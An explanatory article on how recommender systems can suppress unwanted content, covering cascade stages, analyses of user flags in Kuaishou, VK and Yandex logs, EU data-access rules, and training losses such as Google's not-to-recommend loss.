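# Suppressing unwanted recommendations by learning from user feedback, or by filtering without retraining

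## How recommenders work and where unwanted content can be stopped

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that chooses which items to show a user from a collection too large to browse. The items may be videos, posts, songs, products or other people's accounts. Recommenders fill the YouTube home page, the feeds of Instagram, X and TikTok, and the rows of films on Netflix. Many users know the annoyance of pressing "not interested" on a video and seeing a very similar one the next day.

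Engineers can suppress unwanted recommendations in two broad ways. They can learn from users' rejections, either by training the existing recommender on them or by learning a new policy from them. A policy is a rule that chooses which items to display, given the available items and what the system has stored about the user. "Newest first" is a policy, and so is a neural network with billions of parameters. Or engineers can leave the recommender unchanged and filter, replace or reorder its output. Their options depend on how the feed is made and which parts of the system they can access.

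### From millions of items to a handful

Large recommenders usually work in stages, because running an accurate model over every item each time somebody opens an app would take too long. *E2E-GRec* (2025) describes the three standard stages. Retrieval (also called candidate generation) picks a small set of plausible items from as many as billions. Ranking scores those candidates with a heavier model. Reranking then adjusts the scored list for other goals, such as variety. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) adds a moderation step before these, which removes forbidden items for everyone. On the short-video platform in *GoalRank* (2025), which has more than half a billion daily users, retrieval cuts tens of millions of videos to 120, and the user sees six.

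Suppose a user of Instagram's Explore page likes wildlife clips but cannot stand spiders, and one of the videos available to recommend is a twenty-second clip of a tarantula shedding its skin. Meta's description of the page, *Instagram Explore AI system*, gives enough detail to follow the clip through the recommender.

In the first stage, retrieval, Explore gathers up to 1,500 posts that are either by authors the user has engaged with or similar to posts the user has engaged with. The tarantula clip is included because people who watched the same beetle videos as this user also watched it. This stage doesn't involve any judgment that the user likes spiders.

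A light ranking model then cuts the 1,500 items to 100. It is a "two-tower" network, a design that X (2026) also uses for retrieval and explains in the notes to its published feed code. One tower turns the user's history into a list of numbers, the vector **u**, and the other turns each item into a vector **v** of the same length. The dot product **u · v** measures how well the two match, and the model keeps the items with the largest values.

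The surviving 100 go to a larger network, which estimates many probabilities for each item at once. Meta lists dozens of them for Explore. They include the chance that the user will like a post, save it, watch more than 95% of it, leave within three seconds, or click "Not Interested". Something has to turn these into a single order. According to Thorburn and colleagues, the major platforms about which public information exists mostly use a weighted sum:

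score = w₁·P(like) + w₂·P(comment) + w₃·P(share) + …

Each w is a ranking weight, a number that sets how much that kind of action counts. It can be negative for actions that signal disapproval.

Reranking is the first stage that adjusts the list as a whole. Thorburn and colleagues describe how Explore penalises successive posts from the same author. If the tarantula's keeper has three clips near the top, two of them move down, but the user still sees the tarantula on opening the page.

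Platforms filter content at different stages. In Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, a lightweight model selects about 1,000 videos, the system scores the top 200, and it lastly checks videos against the platform's rules. X removes posts from blocked authors and posts with muted words before scoring, then removes spam and gore after selecting the posts to show.

Some companies have begun to merge the stages. At Yandex Music, *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina and Ulianova, 2026) replaced more than 15 candidate generators and the two rankers that followed them with one model. Tencent's *TGR* (2026) aims to combine retrieval, ranking and reranking. These are "generative" recommenders, which produce item identifiers much as a language model produces words. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) finds that such models are commonly used as the retrieval stage of an ordinary cascade. When one model does replace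 every stage, engineers have fewer points at which to intervene, though they can still filter the final list.

### What the models learn from

The networks get their numbers from logs of past behaviour. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan summarises the logic as asking how similar users engaged with similar posts. Two users count as similar mainly because they engaged with the same posts, and two posts mainly because the same users engaged with them. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging twenty seconds and half of them skipped, leaves more than half a million records.

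Most of those records are implicit feedback, behaviour from which the system infers a preference, such as watching, lingering or scrolling on. Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgement, such as pressing "like". Explicit negative feedback covers "report", "not interested", "don't recommend" and "dislike". Implicit negative feedback is behaviour that engineers read as rejection, typically a skip or a very short watch. Below, "flag" means any explicit negative feedback recorded as a yes or no for one user and one item.

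Signals inferred from behaviour are plentiful but often ambiguous, while explicit feedback is clearer but scarcer. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by a working group of recommender experts, places signals on several scales, including one from inferred to stated preferences and another from ambiguous to clear. Dwell time is inferred and ambiguous, since people linger both on things they enjoy and on things that appal them. A setting the user has changed on purpose is stated and clear. Flags are nearer that end, but users rarely press the buttons. Platforms have tended to favour the more plentiful signals. Narayanan cites YouTube researchers who explained in 2016 that they trained on watches rather than thumbs up or down because they had orders of magnitude more watches.

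### Unwanted, disliked, harmful

A recommendation can be bad in several ways. An unwanted item is one the user rejects, whatever anyone else thinks of it. A harmful item is one that is damaging by some standard other than the user's taste, such as a platform's content policy or a guide for parents. A disliked item is a milder case. It fell short of what the user hoped for, as a dull film does, but the user might still be happy to see others of its kind.

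The tarantula clip shows that content can be unwanted without being harmful or poorly rated. It breaks no rule and could hurt nobody. The user may even think it beautifully filmed and give it four stars out of five if asked, but the user never wants to see another. Conversely, a content policy may class a crash-diet video as harmful, but the video is not unwanted for a teenager who saves it and watches it twice. A method that learns only from the teenager's own rejections will therefore never remove it.

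Platforms build some of this distinction into their buttons. In Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, "hide" and "show less" are for matters of taste, and "show less" temporarily lowers the ranking score of a post and others like it. "Report" is for posts that seem to break the rules. Researchers have often been less careful. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* that many studies treat any rating below a cutoff, such as three stars out of five, as a sign that the item was unwanted or harmful, and that others treat a skipped song the same way. Both methods would misclassify the tarantula, which this user rated well and watched to the end.

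### Why a rejected item comes back

Nothing in this machinery has to break for the spiders to keep coming. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a platform gives a weight of 1 to watching to the end, 2 to a like, 3 to a share and −10 to "not interested". (The numbers here are invented.) For this user the model makes the following estimates for two clips:

| | Watch to end | Like | Share | "Not interested" | Score |
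|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarantula | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.020 | 0.75 |
| Heron | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.74 |

The tarantula video is ten times as likely to be rejected, but it still ranks higher. Rejection has a heavy weight, but the model multiplies that weight by a small probability, because people rarely press the button. The resulting penalty is smaller than the score the video gains from people watching it in fascination.

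Engagement is a poor guide to what people want to see. In a 2018 company note quoted by Moehring and colleagues, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with content the closer it comes to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they say afterwards that they did not like it. Zuckerberg called the pattern natural, but Moehring and colleagues argue that it is partly a product of design, because creators learn from the ranking what to make. On either view, a model can predict engagement perfectly and still recommend things people would rather not have seen. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based ranking selected. Platforms funded by advertising keep engagement as the target because they earn more when people stay longer.

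Another reason lies earlier in the process, in retrieval. *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders* (Wang, Halpern and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google, observes that engineers usually train retrieval models to predict only positive interactions. A dislike may be among the model's inputs, but it is often missing from the training objective, the quantity that training pushes up or down. Training then does not penalise the model for retrieving more of what the user disliked, and later stages have to catch each new spider post. On X, a filter removes posts the user has already seen, so the rejected post will not return, but the filter does not block new posts about spiders.

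### Four places to act on a rejection

A user's rejection can take effect in the training objective, the ranking score, the finished list, or software outside the platform. Each needs a different degree of access. In the table, "model weights" means the numbers a network learns in training, not the few ranking weights in the scoring formula.

| Where | What changes | Least access needed |
|---|---|---|
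| Training objective | What the model learns to recommend | Model weights, training code, logged feedback |
| Ranking score | How predictions combine into one number | Each item's predictions, and control of the formula |
| Finished list | Which ranked items reach the screen | The ranked items, usually their scores, and a record of flags |
| Outside software | What the user's own device displays | The displayed list |

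The deepest intervention is to change the training objective. Engineers add a term that penalises the model for recommending items the user rejected, and what the model learns can carry over to items nobody has flagged yet. Learning a whole new policy from feedback is another intervention of this kind. In practice, the platform has to run the training for both.

Changing the ranking score doesn't require changing the retrieval model. In the invented example, moving the weight on "not interested" from −10 to −12 puts the heron first. X already has the predictions this requires, since its model predicts "not interested", block, mute and report, and at least the last three have negative weights. The method depends on a usable prediction of rejection. Meta's estimate for Explore is based partly on how many posts the user has recently marked "not interested", which helps little with a user who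 has never marked any.

A filter on the finished list is model-agnostic, meaning that it works on the output of any recommender without retraining it or having access to its internals. In the set-up of De Toni and colleagues, the ranker scores each item, a later step discards items whose score falls below a threshold, and the user gets the best of what remains. The method still needs the scores, which platforms do not share, so "model-agnostic" mostly means that the platform would have little work to do. A filter can also draw only on the retrieved candidates. If most of them are unwanted, such as spider content, the list comes out short unless something else fills the gaps.

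Software outside the platform, such as a browser extension, works with what the platform has already sent to the screen. It can hide or reorder posts using any rule or model the user chooses, and it needs only the user's permission. It cannot show items that the platform ranked just below the cutoff.

How much an outsider can learn about the inner stages varies, and X is the best-documented case. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced posts backwards through the roughly 615,000 lines of code the company released in 2025. The rule that drops posts older than 48 hours was readable, but the model that scores every post was missing, and all 30 ranking weights were set to a placeholder value of zero. The audit counted 13 such dead ends, where running code relied on something X had not released. In May 2026, X added a small pre-trained version of its ranking model. In August,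 according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), it published its ranking weights, with the weight on a reply down from 13.5 to 5. Anyone can now work out roughly how X would score a post about spiders, though only X can change that score.

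## What reports, dislikes and skips tell a recommender

Most of these methods need a record of what users have rejected. One of the most detailed public records comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with more than 300 million daily users. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) provides a month of logs from 27,285 of the app's users, covering about 322 million recommendations of 32 million different videos. The logs record how long each user watched a video and whether they liked or rejected it. De Toni and colleagues analysed those rejections before designing their filter.

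### How rarely people flag a video

Only about 29% of the users flagged a video during the month by clicking "Do not recommend" or "Report", and De Toni and colleagues studied only this group. After they removed advertisements and items with no duration, such as photos, the data covered 7,601 users, 56 million interactions and 10 million videos. The median user in the group saw 4,623 videos. The analysis counts both kinds of flag together, so it doesn't separate matters of taste from suspected rule-breaking.

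The last column of the table applies each rate to a user who saw the median number of videos.

| Share of videos the user flagged | Users | Share of the group | Flags in the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1% | 4,569 | 60.1% | 1 to 4 |
| 0.1% to 0.3% | 1,909 | 25.1% | 5 to 13 |
| 0.3% to 1% | 827 | 10.9% | 14 to 46 |
| 1% or more | 296 | 3.9% | 47 or more |

Of the users who flagged anything, 60% flagged fewer than one video in 1,000, and over 95% flagged fewer than one in 100. Of all users, including those who never flagged anything, only about one in nine flagged at least one video in 1,000. A typical flagger supplies between one and four negative labels a month. If the user who can't stand spiders flags two tarantula videos, a prank and a disguised advertisement, the recommender has very little evidence that spiders are the problem.

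Dislikes are scarcer still on VK, a large Russian social network. *VK-LSVD* (Poslavsky, Dorn and colleagues, 2026) presents six months of logs from its short-video service. In that time, 10 million users viewed videos 40.8 billion times and pressed "dislike" 11.9 million times. That is one dislike in about 3,400 views, or an average of little more than one per user. Likes were about 99 times as common.

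Listeners on Yandex Music object more readily, judging by the logs in *Yambda-5B* (Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues, 2025). Over 11 months, a million listeners disliked a track about once every 400 listens, or roughly once per person per month. They disliked recommended tracks at almost exactly the same rate as tracks they found themselves.

### What people do when they see a video again

Kuaishou sometimes shows people a video they have already seen. These repeats make up 2.6% of the videos users watched, and they make it possible to compare a person's two reactions to the same video.

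| First viewing | Second viewing | Share of repeated videos | Users with at least one | Mean watch time, first | Mean watch time, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | Not flagged | 99.79% | 100% | 2.71 s | 10.48 s |
| Not flagged | Flagged | 0.11% | 8.69% | 0.50 s | 10.73 s |
| Flagged | Flagged | 0.07% | 6.33% | 7.74 s | 7.85 s |
| Flagged | Not flagged | 0.03% | 1.49% | 1.36 s | 6.46 s |

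In the last two rows, Kuaishou showed the user a video again after the user had flagged it. This happened to about 8% of the users. A list of each user's flags would be enough to prevent it, without machine learning. According to *CoNRec* (2026), a paper on predicting dislikes with language models, current systems typically remove disliked items permanently. Kuaishou may have been unusual in 2022, or its filter may have had gaps.

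The repeats also suggest that a flag is a fairly reliable signal. When users saw a video again, they flagged it about 70% of the time if they had flagged it before, and about one time in 900 if they had not. De Toni and colleagues interpret a second flag as a sign of strong rejection.

The 70% figure may be too high, though. For videos flagged twice, the two viewings have nearly the same mean, spread and upper quartile, while in the other three rows the second viewing is much longer than the first. This pattern would appear if the log recorded some single viewings twice.

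The second row helps explain why a missing flag does not mean the user approved of the video. At least three quarters of the videos that users flagged only on the second viewing had no watch time on the first. Those users had probably not seen enough to object. Others may have disliked the video immediately but not flagged it, because flagging on Kuaishou takes several taps.

### Watching is not approval, and skipping is not rejection

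De Toni and colleagues compared what share of each video Kuaishou users watched and found almost the same distribution for flagged and unflagged videos. Both distributions have one peak near zero and another near 100%. Some users spent longer on a flagged video than the video lasts.

A line of probability shows what follows for a model that tries to infer rejection from watch time:

odds of a flag, given the watch time = odds of a flag × P(watch time | flagged) / P(watch time | not flagged)

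When the two distributions are the same, the fraction equals 1, and knowing the watch time doesn't change the odds. De Toni and colleagues' pooled distributions therefore don't support their suggestion that very short viewings could be an early sign of unwanted content. The repeats support a weaker claim, that a video the user barely watched is riskier to show again than one the user watched through. Their replacement filter relies on this claim.

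A watch time of zero, which accounts for 21% of the interactions that De Toni and colleagues analysed, is also ambiguous in itself. Gao and colleagues explain that Kuaishou has a page of thumbnails, where nothing plays until the user clicks, and a single-column feed, where each video starts by itself. The logs cover both. A zero from the feed means that the user swiped the video away at once, but a zero from the thumbnail page may only mean that the user clicked on something else.

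*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that infers Instagram users' interests from their activity, lists them in plain words and lets users correct them. When 393 users reviewed 7,261 of these interests, they rated about 88.5% as accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% came from content they had viewed without any personal interest in it, as might happen when someone watches in horrified fascination as a tarantula sheds its skin. Another 29% were interests they no longer had.

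The same system lets users declare an interest, so their responses to videos on requested subjects can be compared with their responses to other recommendations. Users liked 11.55% of the videos on requested subjects, against 9.90% of the others. On the controls for more or less of something, they gave 6.44 positive taps for every negative one, against 2.95 for other videos. Yet they also skipped videos on requested subjects within three seconds slightly more often, by 1.6 percentage points, and spent 10% less time on each. A recommender trained only on watch time would therefore favor other videos over the subjects users had asked for. Guo and colleagues did not assign the videos at random, so the two groups may differ in other ways, but users' button presses and watch times clearly conflict.

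People skip many videos, and much of what they skip is close to what they like. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Modeling Passive-Negative Feedback for Short-video Sequential Recommendation*, found that skips on Kuaishou were nearly as common as proper viewings, and explicit rejections far rarer than either. They also compared the categories, at three levels of detail, of skipped and watched videos that appeared close together in a user's history. These pairs often shared even the finest category, and more often than a watched video and a randomly chosen one did. A user who skips a heron clip may therefore have seen enough herons for one evening, or dislike the music, rather than dislike birds.

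### Testing the substitutes for reports

Few datasets contain flags, so researchers often fall back on low ratings or skips. The cutoff for a low rating is sometimes three stars, but *Benefiting from Negative yet Informative Feedback by Contrasting Opposing Sequential Patterns* (2025) uses the median rating for films and toys. For a film service without ratings, it counts a film as negative when the viewer watched less than about 15% of it, which gives roughly the same proportion of negatives as in the other datasets.

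Cutoffs of this kind fix in advance roughly what share of ratings count as rejections. A median splits the ratings near the middle however much viewers liked the films, so if most ratings are four or five stars, a three-star film counts as a rejection. Ratings also leave out much of what people most want to avoid. Someone who hates horror films rarely watches one, and so rarely rates one, and their low ratings are mostly for disappointing films of kinds they enjoy.

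The Kuaishou figures suggest that few skips correspond to flags. If a user saw the median 4,623 videos and 21% of those had no watch time, a rule that treats every zero as a rejection would label about 970 videos as unwanted. If the user flagged four videos, fewer than one label in 200 would match a flag, even if all four were among the 970. The other labels may be right, since people don't flag most of what they dislike, but the logs contain nothing to confirm them. The rule would also miss most of the flagged videos. They have about the same watch-time distribution as the rest, so only around a fifth would have zero watch time.

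Pan and colleagues tested skips as training data for SASRec, a widely used model that predicts the next item from the sequence of earlier ones. The model is usually trained to score videos the user watched above videos drawn at random. Pan and colleagues replaced some of the random videos with ones the user had skipped. On data from Kuaishou and WeChat, this change could make the model's predictions worse. This may be because skipped videos resembled watched ones, so the model had to lower the scores of videos much like those whose scores it had to raise.

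Skips did help when Pan and colleagues built a model designed to use them. The model divides a user's taste into several narrower interests and learns which one is currently active, so a skip can count against one interest without counting against the rest. It outperformed earlier models on both datasets at predicting what people would watch, but that doesn't show that users saw less of what they objected to.

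*Yambda-5B* would allow a direct test of whether song skips can substitute for dislikes, because it records what percentage of each track a listener played and which tracks they disliked. Even an explicit dislike can be temporary, since listeners in the dataset cancelled dislikes 2.43 million times, about once for every five they gave.

Another shortcut is to treat everything the user hasn't liked or clicked as negative, or to treat whatever a model of people's likes ranks lowest as disliked. *CoNRec* objects that a lack of positive feedback usually means indifference. The bottom of the ranking is full of videos in languages the user doesn't speak or about towns they've never heard of. The tarantula clip would be near the top, because the model expects this user to watch it.

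None of the substitutes for a flag records the same information. TikTok seems to treat explicit and implicit signals differently. In most runs of the audit in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), explicit rejection reduced recommendations on a topic more than implicit signs of disinterest did.

### Who flags, and who floods the system with flags

A small minority of users supplies a large share of the flags. For the same amount of viewing, each of the 296 heaviest flaggers on Kuaishou submits at least ten times as many flags as anyone in the largest group of users. Any model or threshold fitted to pooled flags will therefore be skewed towards the habits of those few users. De Toni and colleagues saw this in their own filter, where frequent flaggers made the shared threshold more cautious than other users needed.

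Part of the difference between users probably comes from effort rather than taste. Some people don't know that the controls exist, and others give up when they have to go through several menus, an obstacle that Mozilla tried to remove on YouTube with a one-click button. The majority who don't flag anything may dislike as much as the people who do. The logs contain little information about who these groups are, but *VK-LSVD* includes each user's age, gender and location, so researchers could check whether, for example, older users press "dislike" more often. Researchers can't use the Kuaishou sample to answer such questions for the whole platform, because Gao and colleagues kept only users who had seen at least ten videos from an experiment they were running, which favours heavy users.

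Some people also file reports in bad faith. In December 2021, Meta announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam whose members filed false complaints in bulk to force critics of the government off Facebook. A moderation complaint can remove an account for everyone, so an attacker gains much more from it than from a flag that changes only the flagger's own feed. The danger grows when a platform pools users' flags, which De Toni and colleagues raise as a possible way to help users who rarely flag anything. In one version of their proposal, users would share flags only within trusted groups, such as friends, making it harder for strangers to interfere.

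### Where researchers can find real rejections

In 2025, De Toni and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, only *KuaiRand* offered explicit negative feedback for individual users. Researchers can now also use the logs from Yandex Music and VK, at least for dislikes.

| Dataset | Negative feedback | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| KuaiRand | "Do not recommend" and "Report" on short videos | No ranking scores, and no record of the order of recommendations |
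| YouTube Regrets | Videos that volunteers told Mozilla they regretted watching | Aggregated, with no user profiles |
| Yambda-5B | Dislikes of songs, and cancelled dislikes | Music only, and no reports |
| VK-LSVD | Dislikes of short videos | No original video, sound or text, and one record per user and video |

The gaps limit what researchers can test with each dataset. *KuaiRand* doesn't include Kuaishou's ranking scores, so a filter that works on ranking scores has to be tested on scores from a substitute model. VK's logs combine all of a user's viewings of a video into one record, so researchers can't use them to repeat the comparison of first and second viewings. The VK and Yandex logs both record whether a user disliked an item, but not why.

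*KuaiRand* lets researchers estimate how people react to videos that the recommender would not have selected for them. Ordinary logs can't show this because they contain reactions only to videos that the recommender chose. For about two weeks, Kuaishou replaced about 1.19 million recommendations with random picks from a pool of 7,583 videos, without telling the users. These random picks are less useful for studying flags, which are too rare. At one flag per 1,000 videos, they would yield about 1,200 flags, spread over more than 27,000 people.

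Platforms hold much fuller records, and European law now gives researchers a way to request them. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. There were about 25 of these by September 2026, according to Bruns's conference notes, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways to request data in its *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Researchers can ask a platform directly for public data, such as posts. For restricted data, a national regulator must vet the researchers and send the platform a request on their behalf. Individual users' flags are not public, so a study of them would need a request through a regulator.

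Vetted researchers must belong to a research institution and publish their results free of charge (European Commission, 2025). Their work must also concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures that platforms take against them. A study of harmful videos that users had reported would easily meet this last requirement, but it would be harder to justify studying people who would rather not see spiders, except perhaps to test whether a platform's safety controls work.

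The vetted route opened on 28 October 2025, and progress has been slow. One team applied that day, and the Irish regulator rejected the application in February 2026, after about 80 working days. The team recounts in DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) that the application failed on five of seven points, including proof of the researchers' vetted status and sufficient detail on their independence from commercial interests. Regulators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reports a Commission official's statement that no researcher had yet obtained any data by this route.

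## Training a model on what not to recommend

Platforms can use the flags in their own logs without anyone's permission, and some already train on them. Wang and colleagues describe how Google did this on a short-form content platform with billions of users. They added a term to the retrieval model's training objective that penalized recommending items people had disliked and, in another experiment, items they had skipped.

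### The not-to-recommend loss

Google's model is a recurrent neural network, which reads a user's history item by item and keeps a running summary. The summary serves as the user's vector **u** and, as in Instagram's two-tower model, its dot product with an item's vector **v** is the item's score. A function called the softmax converts the scores of all items into probabilities that add up to 1:

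p = exp(**u · v**) / Σ exp(**u · v′**)

The sum runs over every item **v′** in the catalogue, and p is the probability that the model recommends the item with vector **v**. Computing the full sum at every training step would take too long, so Google estimates it from a sample.

The training objective here is a loss, a number that training reduces. For an item that the user responded to well, the usual loss is −log p, which grows as p falls, so reducing it makes the item more likely to appear. Wang and colleagues add a term for rejected items, −log(1 − p). Since 1 − p is the probability of not recommending the item, this term is close to zero when the item is unlikely to appear and large when it is almost certain to. The full loss is:

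loss = −Σ a · log p (over liked items) − Σ b · log(1 − p) (over rejected items)

The weights a and b can vary between examples. Engineers choose them based on how strong and how common a signal is, and on the relative size of the two sums, so a dislike can count for more than a skip.

Suppose a user dislikes the tarantula clip when the model gives it a high probability. Training reduces the loss by moving the user's vector and the clip's vector apart. Other spider videos have vectors close to the clip's, so their scores for this user fall too, even if nobody has flagged them. The network that produces the user's vector serves everyone, so the adjustment also affects other people with similar histories.

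Google also uses dislikes as inputs. Each item in the user's history is marked as disliked or not, and a skip appears as a short dwell time. The network learns from the training labels what to recommend after a dislike, so once trained, it can use these marks to respond to a new dislike immediately, without retraining.

### Why a negative weight is unstable

There is a simpler way to penalise rejected items, which is to keep the usual loss and give them a negative weight. The term for a rejected item then becomes +b · log p, and reducing it also lowers p. The trouble starts when p is already small. With b set to 1, the slopes of the two losses with respect to p are:

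- negative weight: d(log p)/dp = 1/p
- not-to-recommend: d(−log(1 − p))/dp = 1/(1 − p)

As p approaches zero, the first slope goes to infinity and the second goes to 1. Wang and colleagues call the first case gradient blow-up. (The gradient is the set of slopes that determines how far each training step moves the network's numbers.)

Training acts on p only through the item's score, **u · v**. Under the softmax, a small change in the score changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying each slope by this factor gives the downward push on the score:

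- negative weight: (1/p) × p(1 − p) = 1 − p
- not-to-recommend: 1/(1 − p) × p(1 − p) = p

| Probability of the rejected item | Slope, negative weight | Slope, not-to-recommend | Push on score, negative weight | Push on score, not-to-recommend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.11 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

With an exact softmax, then, the push on the score is finite, but it stays near full strength however unlikely the item is. Because log p has no minimum, training never finishes lowering the score. The dot product makes this worse because the push on each vector, the user's and the item's, is proportional to the other. As the two move in opposite directions, each speeds up the other's growth, and if nothing else holds them back, they grow exponentially. An item that the model would never have recommended can then distort the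 user's vector, which the model also uses to score every other item.

The not-to-recommend loss pushes a rejected item down less as the item becomes less likely, so it mostly affects rejected items that the model would still recommend. But in a very large catalogue almost every item has a tiny probability, so the push may be too weak to matter unless b is large. This is one reason the weights need tuning.

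Wang and colleagues also considered using ordinary softmax training, which already lowers the scores of other items when it raises the score of a liked one. They could have included the disliked item among those other items and given it extra weight. They preferred a separate term because it keeps what the model learns from a dislike apart from what it learns from whichever liked item happened to be nearby.

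Kuaishou's engineers had the same instability when they trained a generative recommender by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward of +1 for a video the user watched longer than most others of similar length, −1 for one the user disliked, and 0 otherwise. The negative rewards could make training collapse even in cases considered stable under the standard safeguards. Kuaishou's remedy limits the gradient from a disliked video to that of −log(1 − p), so the two companies arrived at essentially the same formula.

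Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, identify a further source of instability. Common reinforcement-learning methods multiply each update by the ratio of the item's current probability to its probability when the model generated it. Several of these methods don't cap this ratio for penalised items, so a few examples can dominate training. Zheng and colleagues found that a bounded version trained more stably on public datasets, though their rewards came from another model's scores rather than people's dislikes. Bounding may also reduce the variety of recommendations. *SAGE* (2026) reports that variety collapses under Kuaishou's method, although the method prevents exploding updates.

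### What changed for Google's users

Wang and colleagues tested three ways of using dislikes on the platform's homepage, each against a model that ignored them.

| How the retrieval model used dislikes | Change in dislike rate |
|---|---|
| As an input only | −0.34% (not significant) |
| To delete disliked items from the user's history | −0.84% |
| As an input and as training labels | −2.44% |

Giving the network dislikes as input thus achieved little until training also penalised it for recommending disliked items. The full method reduced repeated dislikes of the same creator by 9.60%. With it, 2.05% fewer users dismissed something, although Google had not trained the model on dismissals. The number of viewers fell by only 0.14%, so a smaller audience doesn't explain the improvement.

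In the platform's immersive feed, the dislike rate fell by 1.10% and repeated dislikes of the same creator by 7.10%. Google's estimate of unsatisfying viewing fell by 0.35%, while its estimate of satisfying viewing didn't change.

These are relative changes. For every 1,000 times users had pressed "dislike", they now pressed it about 976 times, a difference that no individual would notice. But the comparison was demanding, because the ranking model and other later components already responded to dislikes in both groups, so the experiment measured only what retrieval could add.

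In the skip experiment, Wang and colleagues hoped that skips, being much more common, would cover more of what people don't want. With skips as negative labels in the immersive feed, Google's measure of overall enjoyment rose by 0.40%, repeated skips of the same creator fell by 1.44%, and recommendations became 0.88% more diverse. The number of people active for at least an hour a day rose by 0.61%, which is good for the platform but doesn't show that they saw less unwanted content. Wang and colleagues give no dislike rate for this experiment.

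Mei, Bembom and Ehmann (2024), in *Negative Feedback for Music Personalization*, found that skips also helped at the American radio company SiriusXM. They trained a model to predict the next song, using real negative feedback instead of randomly drawn songs. Training took about 60% less time, and accuracy on test data rose by 6%. They also tried drawing very large numbers of random songs, so that some would be hard to tell from the listener's favourites. This helped until the sample contained too many songs that the listener would have liked. Pan and colleagues had less encouraging results on Kuaishou and WeChat, which shows that the benefit depends on the model and the service.

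### Identical histories, with and without a dislike

Live experiments can't isolate the response to a single dislike, because people who press dislike also differ from others in what they watch before and after. Wang and colleagues therefore built a simulation in which everything except the dislike stays the same.

Each simulated user responds at random to 49 recommended items. At the 50th, the simulation splits into two branches. In one, the user watches the item for a long time, and in the other, the user watches it for just as long and then dislikes it. The retrieval model then recommends items for each branch, and the researchers measure the share from the same creator as the 50th item, or from the same cluster of similar content. They run the simulation 2,000 times.

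| How the retrieval model used dislikes | Similar content after a dislike | Same creator after a dislike |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | No change | No change |
| As an input only | −22.7% | −22.8% |
| As an input and as training labels | −60.8% | −64.1% |

The first row must be zero, because a model that receives no dislikes gets the same input in both branches. The second row shows that a model can learn something about dislikes from positive examples alone, presumably because people who dislike an item tend to choose different things next. The labels nearly triple the response. If 10 of the next 100 candidates would have been spider videos, about four would remain after the dislike.

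The 61% reduction in the simulation and the 2.44% fall in live dislikes measure different things. The simulation covers only the moment after a dislike, and only items similar to the disliked one. The live dislike rate covers everything that all users see, and most dislikes are probably of things the user has not objected to before. If 4% of all dislikes (an invented figure) followed an earlier dislike of something similar, preventing 61% of those would reduce the total by only 2.4%. Repeated dislikes of one creator are closer to what the simulation measures, and they fell by more, 9.60%.

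The two measurements also come from different stages of the recommender. The simulation covers the videos that retrieval returns, but a live user sees only those left after ranking. If the ranking model already removes many of the spider videos, removing them earlier changes little of what the user sees.

The choice of comparison may also enlarge the simulated effect. A long viewing normally counts in an item's favour, so the branch without a dislike may contain more similar items than the user would have received before watching. Part of the 61% could come from cancelling that increase. The simulation also stops at the next set of recommendations, so it doesn't show whether similar items return a week later.

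### Graphs with likes and dislikes

Academic researchers have often approached negative feedback through graphs in which users and items are points, and a line joins each user to the items they rated or watched. A graph neural network computes a user's vector by combining the vectors of the items joined to that user, which in turn combine the vectors of other users. This works for likes because people who like the same things tend to be similar. Disliking the same film is weaker evidence of similarity, since one person may find it too violent and another too slow.

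*SiReN* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2021) splits the graph of users and items into one graph of high ratings and one of low ratings. A graph neural network processes the high ratings, and a simpler network, which doesn't pass information between neighbours, processes the low ones. Each user and item then has two vectors, and a third component learns how much weight to give each vector. On ratings of films, books and local businesses, the method produced more accurate recommendations than models that discarded the low ratings.

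Sign-aware models of this kind may sound like a way to suppress disliked items, but SiReN's loss does something milder. For a highly rated item, training tries to put its score above that of an item the user has never rated. For a low-rated item, the loss is:

−log σ(c × score of low-rated item − score of unrated item), with c greater than 1

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If c is 2 and the unrated item scores 6, the low-rated item only has to score above 3. This term only ever raises the low-rated item's score, though it stops sooner than it would for a favourite. Such a model treats a two-star film as a weak like, which is reasonable if people mostly rate films they chose to watch, but makes no sense for a video that somebody reported.

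Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SIGformer*, argue that splitting the graph loses information held in paths that mix likes and dislikes. If two users dislike the same video and one of them likes a different one, the other user may like it too. SIGformer keeps a single graph and learns a value for each type of path. It also gives users and items coordinates that bring users closer to items they like and, depending on a tunable constant, push them away from items they dislike.

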